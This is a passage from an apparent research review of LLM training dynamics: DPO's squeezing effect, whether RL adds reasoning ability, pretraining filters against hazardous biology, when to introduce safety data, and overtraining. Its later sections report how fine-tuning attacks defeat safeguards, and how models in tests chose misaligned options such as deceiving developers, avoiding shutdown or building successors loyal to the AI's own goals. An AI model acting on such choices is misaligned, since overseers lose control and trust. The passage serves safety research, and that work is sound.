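The new method was slightly worse before DPO, as expected after training on inferior answers, but better afterwards. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the judges disagree, and a score of 51.5% from 1,000 comparisons is indistinguishable from a tie. The second copy also trained on twice as much text, so some of the gain may come from that rather than from less squeezing. But most tracked answers lost probability more slowly, and the most likely tokens gained less, as the explanation predicts.

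*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, attributes squeezing to pairs that are too easy rather than to preference tuning itself. DPO's push on a pair weakens only slowly as the pair's margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair whose margin has grown by 10 nats still gets more than half of its original push. Much of the training can therefore go into lowering the probability of answers the model would never have given.

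### When the two answers are too similar

Squeezing can't be the whole explanation. If both answers are single tokens, the model predicts them from the same text, and the two pushes' effects on the scores of other answers cancel. In the three-answer example, preferring the second answer to the third changes the scores by 0, +1 and −1. The probabilities become 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, so the preferred answer's probability nearly doubles. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation and argue that squeezing matters when the preceding text differs, as it does once two longer answers diverge.

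Yet Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that preferred answers can fall even when they are one token long. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement, then used DPO on a single prompt to make them prefer one word to another. The table gives the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
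|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mainly "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" and other forms of "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" and other forms of "sure" |

The first case is harmless because the answer still expresses agreement and differs only in spacing or capitalization. In the other cases, some of the probability goes to words with a different or opposite meaning.

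Razin and colleagues trace this to the output matrix, where words with related meanings have similar rows. The simplified calculation above left out changes to the model's internal vector. DPO moves that vector in the direction of the preferred word's row minus the rejected word's row, so any other word whose row points in that direction also gains.

A made-up example shows how this can backfire. Suppose each row is a single number for agreement: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector by $-1-(-1.5) = +0.5$. The score for "Yes" rises by 0.5, while "No" falls by 0.5 and "Never" by 0.75. The DPO loss improves because the gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, but "Yes" has become more likely relative to both.

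For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = s^+ \cdot s^- - \lVert s^+ \rVert^2$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the sums of the last-layer vectors over the preferred and rejected answers. A higher score means the preferred answer is more likely to fall. The theory treats the internal vectors as if training could change each one freely, which isn't true of a real transformer. Even so, the score identified the pairs that caused most of the fall in two real preference datasets, while other similarity measures did not.

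Razin and colleagues used preference tuning to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores from the training data prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. Whether a fall in the preferred answer's probability is harmful therefore depends on which answers gain probability, which the DPO loss doesn't measure.

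### From one update to a long run

The three-factor formula is an approximation for small steps. In the three-answer example with a step of 1, it predicts that the log-probability of the first answer will rise by 0.195, but the true rise is 0.140. The predicted probabilities add up to 1.06 instead of 1. With a step of 0.1, the error in the first answer's rise falls to about 4%. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

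Over a long training run, the bigger problem is that $K$ changes along with the weights. Ren and Sutherland assume only that the relative influence of different examples stays fairly stable. In their digit network, the size of $K$ changed a lot, but the ranking of digits by similarity mostly stabilized. Computing $K$ for a language model would have taken too much compute, so they tracked an indirect estimate, which was fairly stable during fine-tuning. These results support using the formula to explain trends in a short run, but not to add up exact changes over thousands of updates.

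The formula also assumes fixed text. When a model writes its own answer, one changed word alters the context for every word after it. The original analysis therefore doesn't directly cover most reinforcement learning, though Ren's thesis extends it to one such method.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, a September 2026 study of models that keep training on new material, replace the fixed similarity with one that researchers can recalculate during training. For a trained token $u$ and an observed token $o$,

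$$\Delta \ln \pi(o) \approx \eta\,(g_o \cdot g_u)(h_o \cdot h_u) + \eta\,(W^{\top} g_o)\cdot(W^{\top} g_u)\,S$$

Here $g$ is the push on the scores, $h$ is the last-layer vector, $W$ is the output matrix, and $S$ measures how similar the two contexts are across the layers. The first term is large mainly when both examples involve the same tokens. The second term lets different tokens affect each other through $W$.

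The second term helps match English questions with their translations, which share few tokens. In a test with Qwen2.5 1.5B, adding the term raised accuracy from 44.5% to 60.0% on GSM8K and from 48.8% to 62.5% on MMLU. HyperINF, an older method that needs gradients, did worse on GSM8K (37.0%) but better on MMLU (69.4%).

The scores can also help choose training data. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the 5% of GSM8K problems with the highest scores, and it reached 63.6% accuracy, compared with 61.0% when the same model was fine-tuned on a random 5%. The gain is modest, and the method simplifies the network by ignoring most of the paths through which an update can act.

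Negative scores predict forgetting, which Ren and colleagues divide into collision and erosion. Collision comes from a few updates that strongly contradict what the model expects. They detect these with a quantity called token energy:

$$E = 1 - 2\pi(y) + \sum_j \pi_j^2$$

where $y$ is the token the model is training on. With probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, training on the third answer has an energy of 1.46, while training on the first has only 0.16. Erosion comes from many weak conflicts that push in the same direction. Ren and colleagues report that filtering out the highest-energy updates reduced collision, while giving the new material a distinct answer format reduced erosion.

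Long training also changed the output matrix so that it passed on weaker learning signals for future tasks, and the model became slower to learn. Restoring the matrix brought back part of its lost learning speed.

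## Whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers, whereas preference tuning usually relies on answers that someone has already written and ranked. RL raises scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether the model learns to solve new problems or just becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

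### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests. The model tries each problem several times, and a correct try gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The most common method in the studies below, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the tries at one problem with each other:

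$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for try $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. Training raises the probability of the tokens in tries with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. If two of eight tries are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

If all eight tries are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has less than a 1% chance of getting at least one of eight tries right. This is a good reason to doubt that the method can teach much that the model couldn't already do.

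### Counting problems solved in many tries

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ tries is correct. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

An answer the model finds in 2% of tries turns up at least once in 100 tries about 87% of the time. In practice, researchers draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

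The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no correct one.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. Suppose a base model solves each problem on a test in 2% of tries, so its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99%. If after training it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both measures are 50%.

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. With 128 tries on the Minerva test, the 32-billion-weight base model scored about 9 points higher than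 the trained version. Results were similar for programming problems and for mathematics problems with pictures.

The researchers also followed Qwen2.5 7B through training on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH. They tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection and on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems:

| Updates | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
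|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, the trained model could no longer solve about 43 problems that the base model could solve in 256 tries. On MATH500, it lost only four. All six RL algorithms in one comparison scored slightly above the base model on MATH500 at 256 tries. The evidence that RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve is therefore stronger for long training on hard problems than for RL in general.

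The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had missed. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

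Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that were easy to guess and read the model's reasoning on the hardest of the rest. The base model had solved seven of these. It had reasoned correctly at least once on five, never on one, and the other case was unclear. On coding problems, guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

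A small model can learn to solve more problems by training on a stronger model's solutions. Yue and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math 7B fine-tuned on solutions from the larger DeepSeek-R1. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries they allowed.

### One format from the pretraining data

Qwen's developer has not published the pretraining text for its models, so Yue and colleagues couldn't check what the base models had been trained on. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models of 150 million and 1 billion weights on mathematical text and three collections of solved problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 give solutions as computer code, in recognisably different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in ordinary language.

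At first the smaller model used all three formats. Within one pass through the GSM8K training problems, RL moved it almost entirely to TinyGSM's format, and its accuracy rose most during this shift. Its pass@64 fell slightly towards the end. The larger model, pretrained on the same mix, moved to ordinary language instead, even though it had used that format least and had been more accurate with TinyGSM's.

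Reinforcement learning didn't always lead to the better format. When the smaller model had been pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, it ended up using TinyGSM's format, which was more accurate. When the pretraining data included eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the model ended up using that dataset's format and became less accurate.

Choosing a format doesn't explain all of the improvement. RL on GSM8K problems alone raised one of the larger models from 33.4% to 43.8% on the harder MATH500. Another model, which had been trained on solved problems only from TinyGSM, rose from 4.8% to 9.6%. On AIME problems, pass@64 improved while pass@1 hardly changed, whereas sharpening should do the opposite.

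### A few decisive tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the tokens responsible for RL's improvement of Qwen3-4B-Base, which rose from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. They had the base model write each solution, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions occurred at only about 4% of positions, yet they raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is about nine-tenths of the gain from RL. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

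The base model could evidently do most of the work once the trained model had made a few choices for it, but the experiment doesn't show that the base model could have found those choices alone. Zhang and Lu's team got no consistent improvement on AIME when they used a sampling method that favours whole answers to which the base model already gives a high probability. This suggests that RL does more than sharpen the original probabilities. However, the sampling method is only approximate, and it left more solutions unfinished or stuck in repetition.

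On easier problems, the base model can often already produce the solution before RL. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all of them within 64 tries. Short training mainly improved the format of the answers, while longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

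### Solutions that the base model almost never finds

The best-known claim that RL does teach new abilities comes from *ProRL* (2025), a study of unusually long RL training. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, summarise it as evidence that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems the base model fails even with extensive sampling. They point out that with an ordinary language model, it is hard to tell whether a new solution was absent before RL or just rare.

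Researchers tested whether reinforcement learning (RL) teaches new abilities by inventing a task with known rules. A rule might allow "b" to expand into "dff", or "dff" to contract back into "b". They pretrained a transformer on chains of these single steps, then used RL to teach it to contract a long string to one letter. The model had only 256 tokens for its answer, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time. Before RL, the model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems with 1,024 tries, and none at the two hardest levels. After RL, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries.

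During reinforcement learning, the model combined steps, although pretraining had included only single steps. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" can go straight to "a". Valid combinations became more common from about update 5,000 and were more common than single steps by about update 12,500.

Training on the model's own successful tries alone improved results faster at first, but then stalled. The model kept making invalid combinations, because a lucky answer can contain a bad step and imitation copies the whole answer. GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose $n$ of $G$ tries succeed, and a certain step occurs in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. The push on that step is proportional to

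$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

If an invalid step occurs in 1 of 4 successes and 9 of 12 failures, the difference between the two rates is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the step less likely.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. After training, it found short solutions within 16 tries that it had rarely found in 1,024 before, and it could use the new combined steps with variables it hadn't practised on. But answers were limited in length, and with more room the base models might have solved some of these problems step by step. The experiments therefore show that RL can teach a faster procedure, but not that the models needed RL to find the answers.

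### When training adds ability

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) argue in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* that both sides are right under different conditions. (This is a different Yue.) They pretrained models with 100 million weights on invented word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them with RL on problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

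| Operations in the test problem | Base model with 128 tries | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Solves nearly all | Raises pass@1 but not pass@128 |
| 11 to 14 | Solves some | Raises pass@128 if RL uses problems of this length |
| 15 to 20 | Solves almost none | Raises pass@128 if RL uses problems with 11 to 14 operations |

Pass@128 rose by up to 42 points. Training worked best on problems the model usually fails but sometimes solves. GRPO needs such problems because the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt gets the same reward.

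Yue and colleagues saw little gain on MATH500 because the base model already reached 96.2% in 256 tries, which left little room for improvement. On Omni-MATH, training lowered the score even though the base model had reached only 69.1%, so a lack of room doesn't explain that result.

What RL can teach also depends on the pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue moved the same arithmetic into a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. RL failed in the new setting if simple examples from it made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. When they made up 1%, RL taught the model to solve problems of up to 20 operations in that setting, although those examples had only two.

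Mid-training can supply such preparation. With the same amount of compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest that differences in mid-training may also explain why Qwen models usually gain more from RL than Llama models.

A reward for partial success can get training started even when the model never gets a whole answer right. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) taught two Qwen2.5-VL models, which handle images as well as text, to solve nine-piece jigsaw puzzles. Before training, neither model solved any of 100 test puzzles. After 27,360 updates, the model with 3 billion weights solved 66% and the one with 7 billion solved 75%. A random arrangement has a 1 in 362,880 chance of being right, but the reward also counted the share of pieces in the right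 place, so the models could learn from wrong answers.

The models trained in these studies had at most 32 billion weights, and the most carefully controlled experiments used far smaller models. The same conditions may not determine whether models learn new abilities in the much larger training runs at commercial developers.

### Narrowing of candidate tokens

*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) explains lost coverage by tracking the most likely candidates for each next token. During GRPO, the top candidate gained probability and plausible alternatives lost it. Correct tries contribute because the model samples the top candidate most often and so reinforces it most. Wrong tries can also contribute, through the squeezing effect described earlier, when the penalised token is not the top candidate.

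If candidate $v$ has probability $p_v$, the expected number of different tokens in $K$ tries is

$$\sum_v \big[1-(1-p_v)^K\big]$$

If three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, eight tries produce 2.2 different tokens on average. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, eight tries produce only 1.2, because most of them choose the same token, so extra tries add little.

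Peng and colleagues changed GRPO to share part of the reward for a correct try among the top candidates, and to penalise the top candidate more heavily when a try fails. On average over six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math 7B trained this way beat its base model by 17.6 points at pass@1 and 4.1 at pass@256. For Qwen2.5 32B, the gain was 19.6 points at pass@1 but only 0.6 at pass@128. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, though the evidence that it widens that range is weak for the larger model.

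Simpler remedies have mixed results. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its original probabilities. In *Echo Chamber*, a stronger penalty kept pass@64 stable, but Yue and colleagues found that adding a weak one lowered pass@128. They also made the trained model's sampling as random as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many tries.

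### Why old abilities survive better

The jigsaw experiment also compared RL with supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the 7-billion-weight model's scores on the puzzles and on three older abilities:

| Training | Jigsaws | Finding a described object | Reading documents | College-level questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 51.3 |
| RL | 75 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 80 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 22.4 |
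| Fine-tuning on reasoning by GPT-4o | 78 | 52.5 | 92.1 | 46.1 |
| Fine-tuning on correct tries from RL | 81 | 81.4 | 93.5 | 48.8 |

Fine-tuning taught the model the puzzles in far fewer updates than RL but did much more damage to its older abilities. The last row shows that the training text accounts for much of the difference in damage. When Zhang and Dong's team fine-tuned the model on correct attempts saved from the RL run, it kept most of its older abilities.

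They explain this with the framework that Ren and Sutherland developed for fine-tuning. Text that the model wrote itself is already fairly likely under its current weights, so learning it takes smaller changes. GPT-4o's reasoning was much less likely under those weights, and training on bare answers had the strongest influence on predictions for older tasks. RL's advantage may also come partly from its settings. It used a tenth of the learning rate and a penalty for moving away from the original model, which could explain why it still preserved more than fine-tuning on the same kind of text.

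Some of the damage may be to the form of the answers, as in the Wikipedia experiments described earlier. After fine-tuning on bare puzzle solutions, the model scored zero on MMStar, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score higher.

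## How the timing of training data changes behaviour

In the jigsaw experiment, the choice of fine-tuning text strongly affected how much of the model's older abilities survived. Developers can also choose when a model trains on a certain kind of text, or leave that text out. Safety training usually comes at the end, after the model has learned whatever was in its pretraining data. Several groups have tested what happens when developers intervene earlier.

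### Knowledge left out from the start

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so a safeguard is of little use if later training removes it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build a safeguard into pretraining by filtering out text about biology that might help someone make a weapon.

The models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training text. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list based on papers about hazardous biology. The strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in pretraining and 9% in mid-training. A weaker version used a small classifier to check the flagged mid-training documents and removed only about 5% of the documents in mid-training. The filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text so that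 every model trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio, the standard test for this kind of knowledge, by always choosing the longest of the four answers. O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50%. They therefore kept 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone. They also used 1,076 questions in a harder format, in which the model gives a probability to each written-out answer without seeing the others.

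The filtered models scored at chance in the harder format. On the multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but not as badly as models with the best safeguard added after pretraining. Their scores on common sense, reading and subjects other than biology did not clearly fall.

### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

That later safeguard, circuit breaking, trains small additional matrices that rotate the model's internal vectors for hazardous text to be at right angles to their original direction, while leaving the vectors for ordinary text unchanged. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering.

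After O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't rise. The models with circuit breaking still stored most of the hazardous knowledge, like the hidden facts described earlier, while the filtered models had little of it to recover.

A determined attacker would train the model on the subject that was filtered out. The researchers tested this with about 10,000 updates on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers. The filtered models resisted much better than models with circuit breaking. Safeguards added after pretraining have typically failed within several hundred updates. The experiment shows that filtering makes the knowledge harder to restore. More training might still restore it, since 305 million tokens is less than 0.1% of what these models had trained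 on.

Filtering also did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered well, because they could still find answers in a passage. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. But no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

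Adding false information to the mid-training data worked poorly. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, but training on these versions often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them. The fake papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Starting safety data at different points

Refusing a harmful request differs from not knowing the answer because the model has to recognise that the request is harmful. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared four models, each with 1.7 billion weights and trained on 600 billion tokens. All four could begin with text judged safe. One model received safety material from the start, one after 20% of training, one after 60%, and one not at all.

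A language model rewrote harmful web pages to explain why the content was dangerous, and turned the worst of them into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. Some versions also had a special marker at random points in harmful text, so the model being trained learned to predict the marker when text was harmful.

The marker makes a guided search possible. The program writes ten candidate continuations at once and repeatedly discards the half that the model considers most likely to lead to the marker. The best starting point depended on whether the researchers used this search or ordinary sampling:

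| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with guided search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on school mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Against attack text optimised for each model | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining. A model trained without harmful requests has no chance to learn to refuse them. This is consistent with the biology results, because leaving out text can still keep a model from learning a fact.

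An early start probably helped the guided search because the model had longer to learn what the marker means. In support of this, a simple classifier could most easily tell safe from harmful text using the internal vectors of models trained with the marker from the beginning. However, these models were also easier to attack than those with a later start (last row of the table), which complicates the explanation.

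The reason a delay would help with ordinary sampling is less clear. Sam and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a model may learn safety material better once it has a general grasp of language, and that earlier training on this material may produce only shallow rules.

The experiment changes the amount of safety material along with its timing. A model that starts on the mixture containing this material at 0% of training trains on 600 billion tokens of it, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion at 60%. Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently make models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results. But there could be a best amount as well as a best time. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give every model the same amount of safety material and vary only the timing.

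The early start had no obvious downside. Average scores on seven general tests were 37.2% with a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20% and 35.6% at 60%. The models that started early also answered harmless requests slightly more often under ordinary sampling.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining text contains a lot of writing about AI, from research papers to film scripts about murderous computers. If a model learns from this how an AI is expected to behave, it might behave that way when told it is an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*. Misalignment here means acting against what developers or users intend, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

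Their baseline started from O'Brien's unfiltered 6.9-billion-weight model. They tested it on 4,174 invented situations, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or its own. For 2,671 of the situations, other language models wrote thousands of articles, stories and papers about AIs facing similar choices. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they could be used to check whether the effect spread.

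The baseline model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time on the first set. Filtering out most writing about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs, at about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%, while adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised it to 51%. On the situations without matching documents, the documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but those about misbehaving AIs made no difference.

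To test timing, the researchers added documents throughout training, only during mid-training, or only in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens at the end. They then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The figures below are rates of choosing the misaligned option when the prompt identified the model as an AI:

| Documents added | When | Before post-training | After post-training |
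|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Well-behaved AIs | Throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Well-behaved AIs | Mid-training only | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Well-behaved AIs | Extra final stage | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Misbehaving AIs | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Misbehaving AIs | Mid-training only | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Misbehaving AIs | Extra final stage | 73.5% | 47.5% |

Documents added later in training had a larger immediate effect, but post-training removed more of it. The model that saw good examples throughout kept about 81% of its advantage over the baseline, compared with 61% for the model that saw them only in the final stage and 54% for the one that saw them only in mid-training. The final-stage model still ended up almost as good as the model that saw them throughout, with 500 million tokens of these documents instead of 5.5 billion. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful,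 honest and harmless, the two were practically tied, at 9.3% and 9.4%.

The most surprising result is that, after post-training, the model with bad examples added throughout chose the misaligned option less often than the baseline did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour might make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. This would fit the poor safety of models pretrained only on safe text, but it doesn't fully explain the result. The model's misalignment rate had already dropped sharply during the first 2,000 updates of mid-training, although the share of bad examples in its text stayed the same. They have no clear explanation for this drop.

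Post-training made the models trained on good examples slightly worse. The researchers think this is because its safety data dealt mostly with people misusing AI, not with AIs deceiving people or seeking power. Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions barely changed the models' misalignment rates.

Small differences between rows may be due to chance, because the researchers trained only one model per condition. The models trained with good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on general tests. The more important limits are that the test measured choices between two written options, not actions, and that the training documents closely resembled the test. Fiction worked much less well, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a kind AI companion. Either the stories contained too little about how AIs behave,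 or a model needs examples close to the situations on the test.

### Why the studies favour different times

Sam and colleagues got their safest results under ordinary sampling when they introduced the safety material partway through pretraining, while Tice and colleagues found that even a brief final stage was effective. Much of the difference comes from what each study means by "late". Sam's latest start still left 240 billion tokens of training on the mixture containing safety material, whereas Tice's final stage lasted only about 240 updates.

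Half of the text in that final stage was about AI behaviour, compared with about 1% in mid-training, and the learning rate rose again before falling to zero. The large effect of the late documents may therefore be due as much to their concentration and the higher learning rate as to their timing. Single documents inserted during OLMo 2 1B's mid-training also had larger immediate effects when the learning rate was higher.

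The two studies also tested different abilities. Sam's models had to handle many kinds of harmful requests, some from attackers, and the best time to start depended on the sampling method. Tice's models had to predict which of two actions an AI would take. A short burst of examples may be enough for predicting actions but not for handling harmful requests, though neither team tried the other's schedule on its own test.

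### Longer pretraining and later fine-tuning

The length of pretraining can also change how a model responds to later training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of the first-generation OLMo 1B from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on general tests. The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about as well as the one from 1.5 trillion.

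Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't see it in OLMo 7B, which they followed to the same 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the larger one might not have trained long enough.

The checkpoints came from one run, so they differed in learning rate as well as in training length. To isolate the effect of training length, the researchers trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, letting the learning rate fall to zero each time. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer.

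Progressive sensitivity means that fine-tuning does more damage to a model the longer it has been pretrained. A longer run doesn't always give a worse result, because the base model also improves. Overtraining begins when the extra damage from fine-tuning outweighs the improvement in the base model.

A simple two-layer linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. If the $n$-th pattern has strength $\sigma_n$, learning it changes the expected loss after noise by at least

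$$\Delta L = (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\gamma$ is the size of the noise. Learning the pattern removes an error of $\sigma_n^2$, but it also gives the noise something new to disturb, at a cost of $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. A pattern of strength 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, while one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Long training mostly adds weak patterns, so eventually each new one costs more than it gains.

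A lower learning rate in fine-tuning reduces the damage from overtraining, but the model may then fail to learn the new task well. Even when the learning rate was tuned for each task, overtraining still hurt performance on some tasks, though not on others. In their work on invented facts, Kim and colleagues also found that late OLMo checkpoints did worse only at a high learning rate.

### Sharpness and the learning rate

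Two later studies trace the sensitivity to the shape of the loss around the finished weights. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$, and pretraining has already made the gradient small, the pretraining loss rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H\,\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves and $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of the change. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the weights move and how steeply the loss curves that way. Researchers call a model with high curvature sharp.

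*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) argues that lowering the learning rate late in pretraining makes models sharper. With ordinary gradient descent, sharpness (the greatest curvature of the loss) tends to rise until it reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, because updates become unstable beyond that. Reducing the rate to a tenth therefore lets sharpness grow tenfold. The exact limit may not apply to language models, which use Adam and usually see their data only once, but several studies have found sharper models after the rate falls.

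A higher learning rate during fine-tuning can also make a model lose more of what it knew, even if it learns the new data equally well. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights at several rates and compared them at the same fine-tuning loss. Higher rates left the models worse at general tasks and rotated their internal vectors further from those of the base model.

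Springer's small models all ended training at a learning rate of zero, yet they still became more sensitive with longer training, so the final learning rate alone can't fully explain the effect. But longer runs also include more updates at low learning rates, which may give the curvature more time to grow.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the sharpness directly. Their method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after a small change in the worst direction:

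$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Each update first moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

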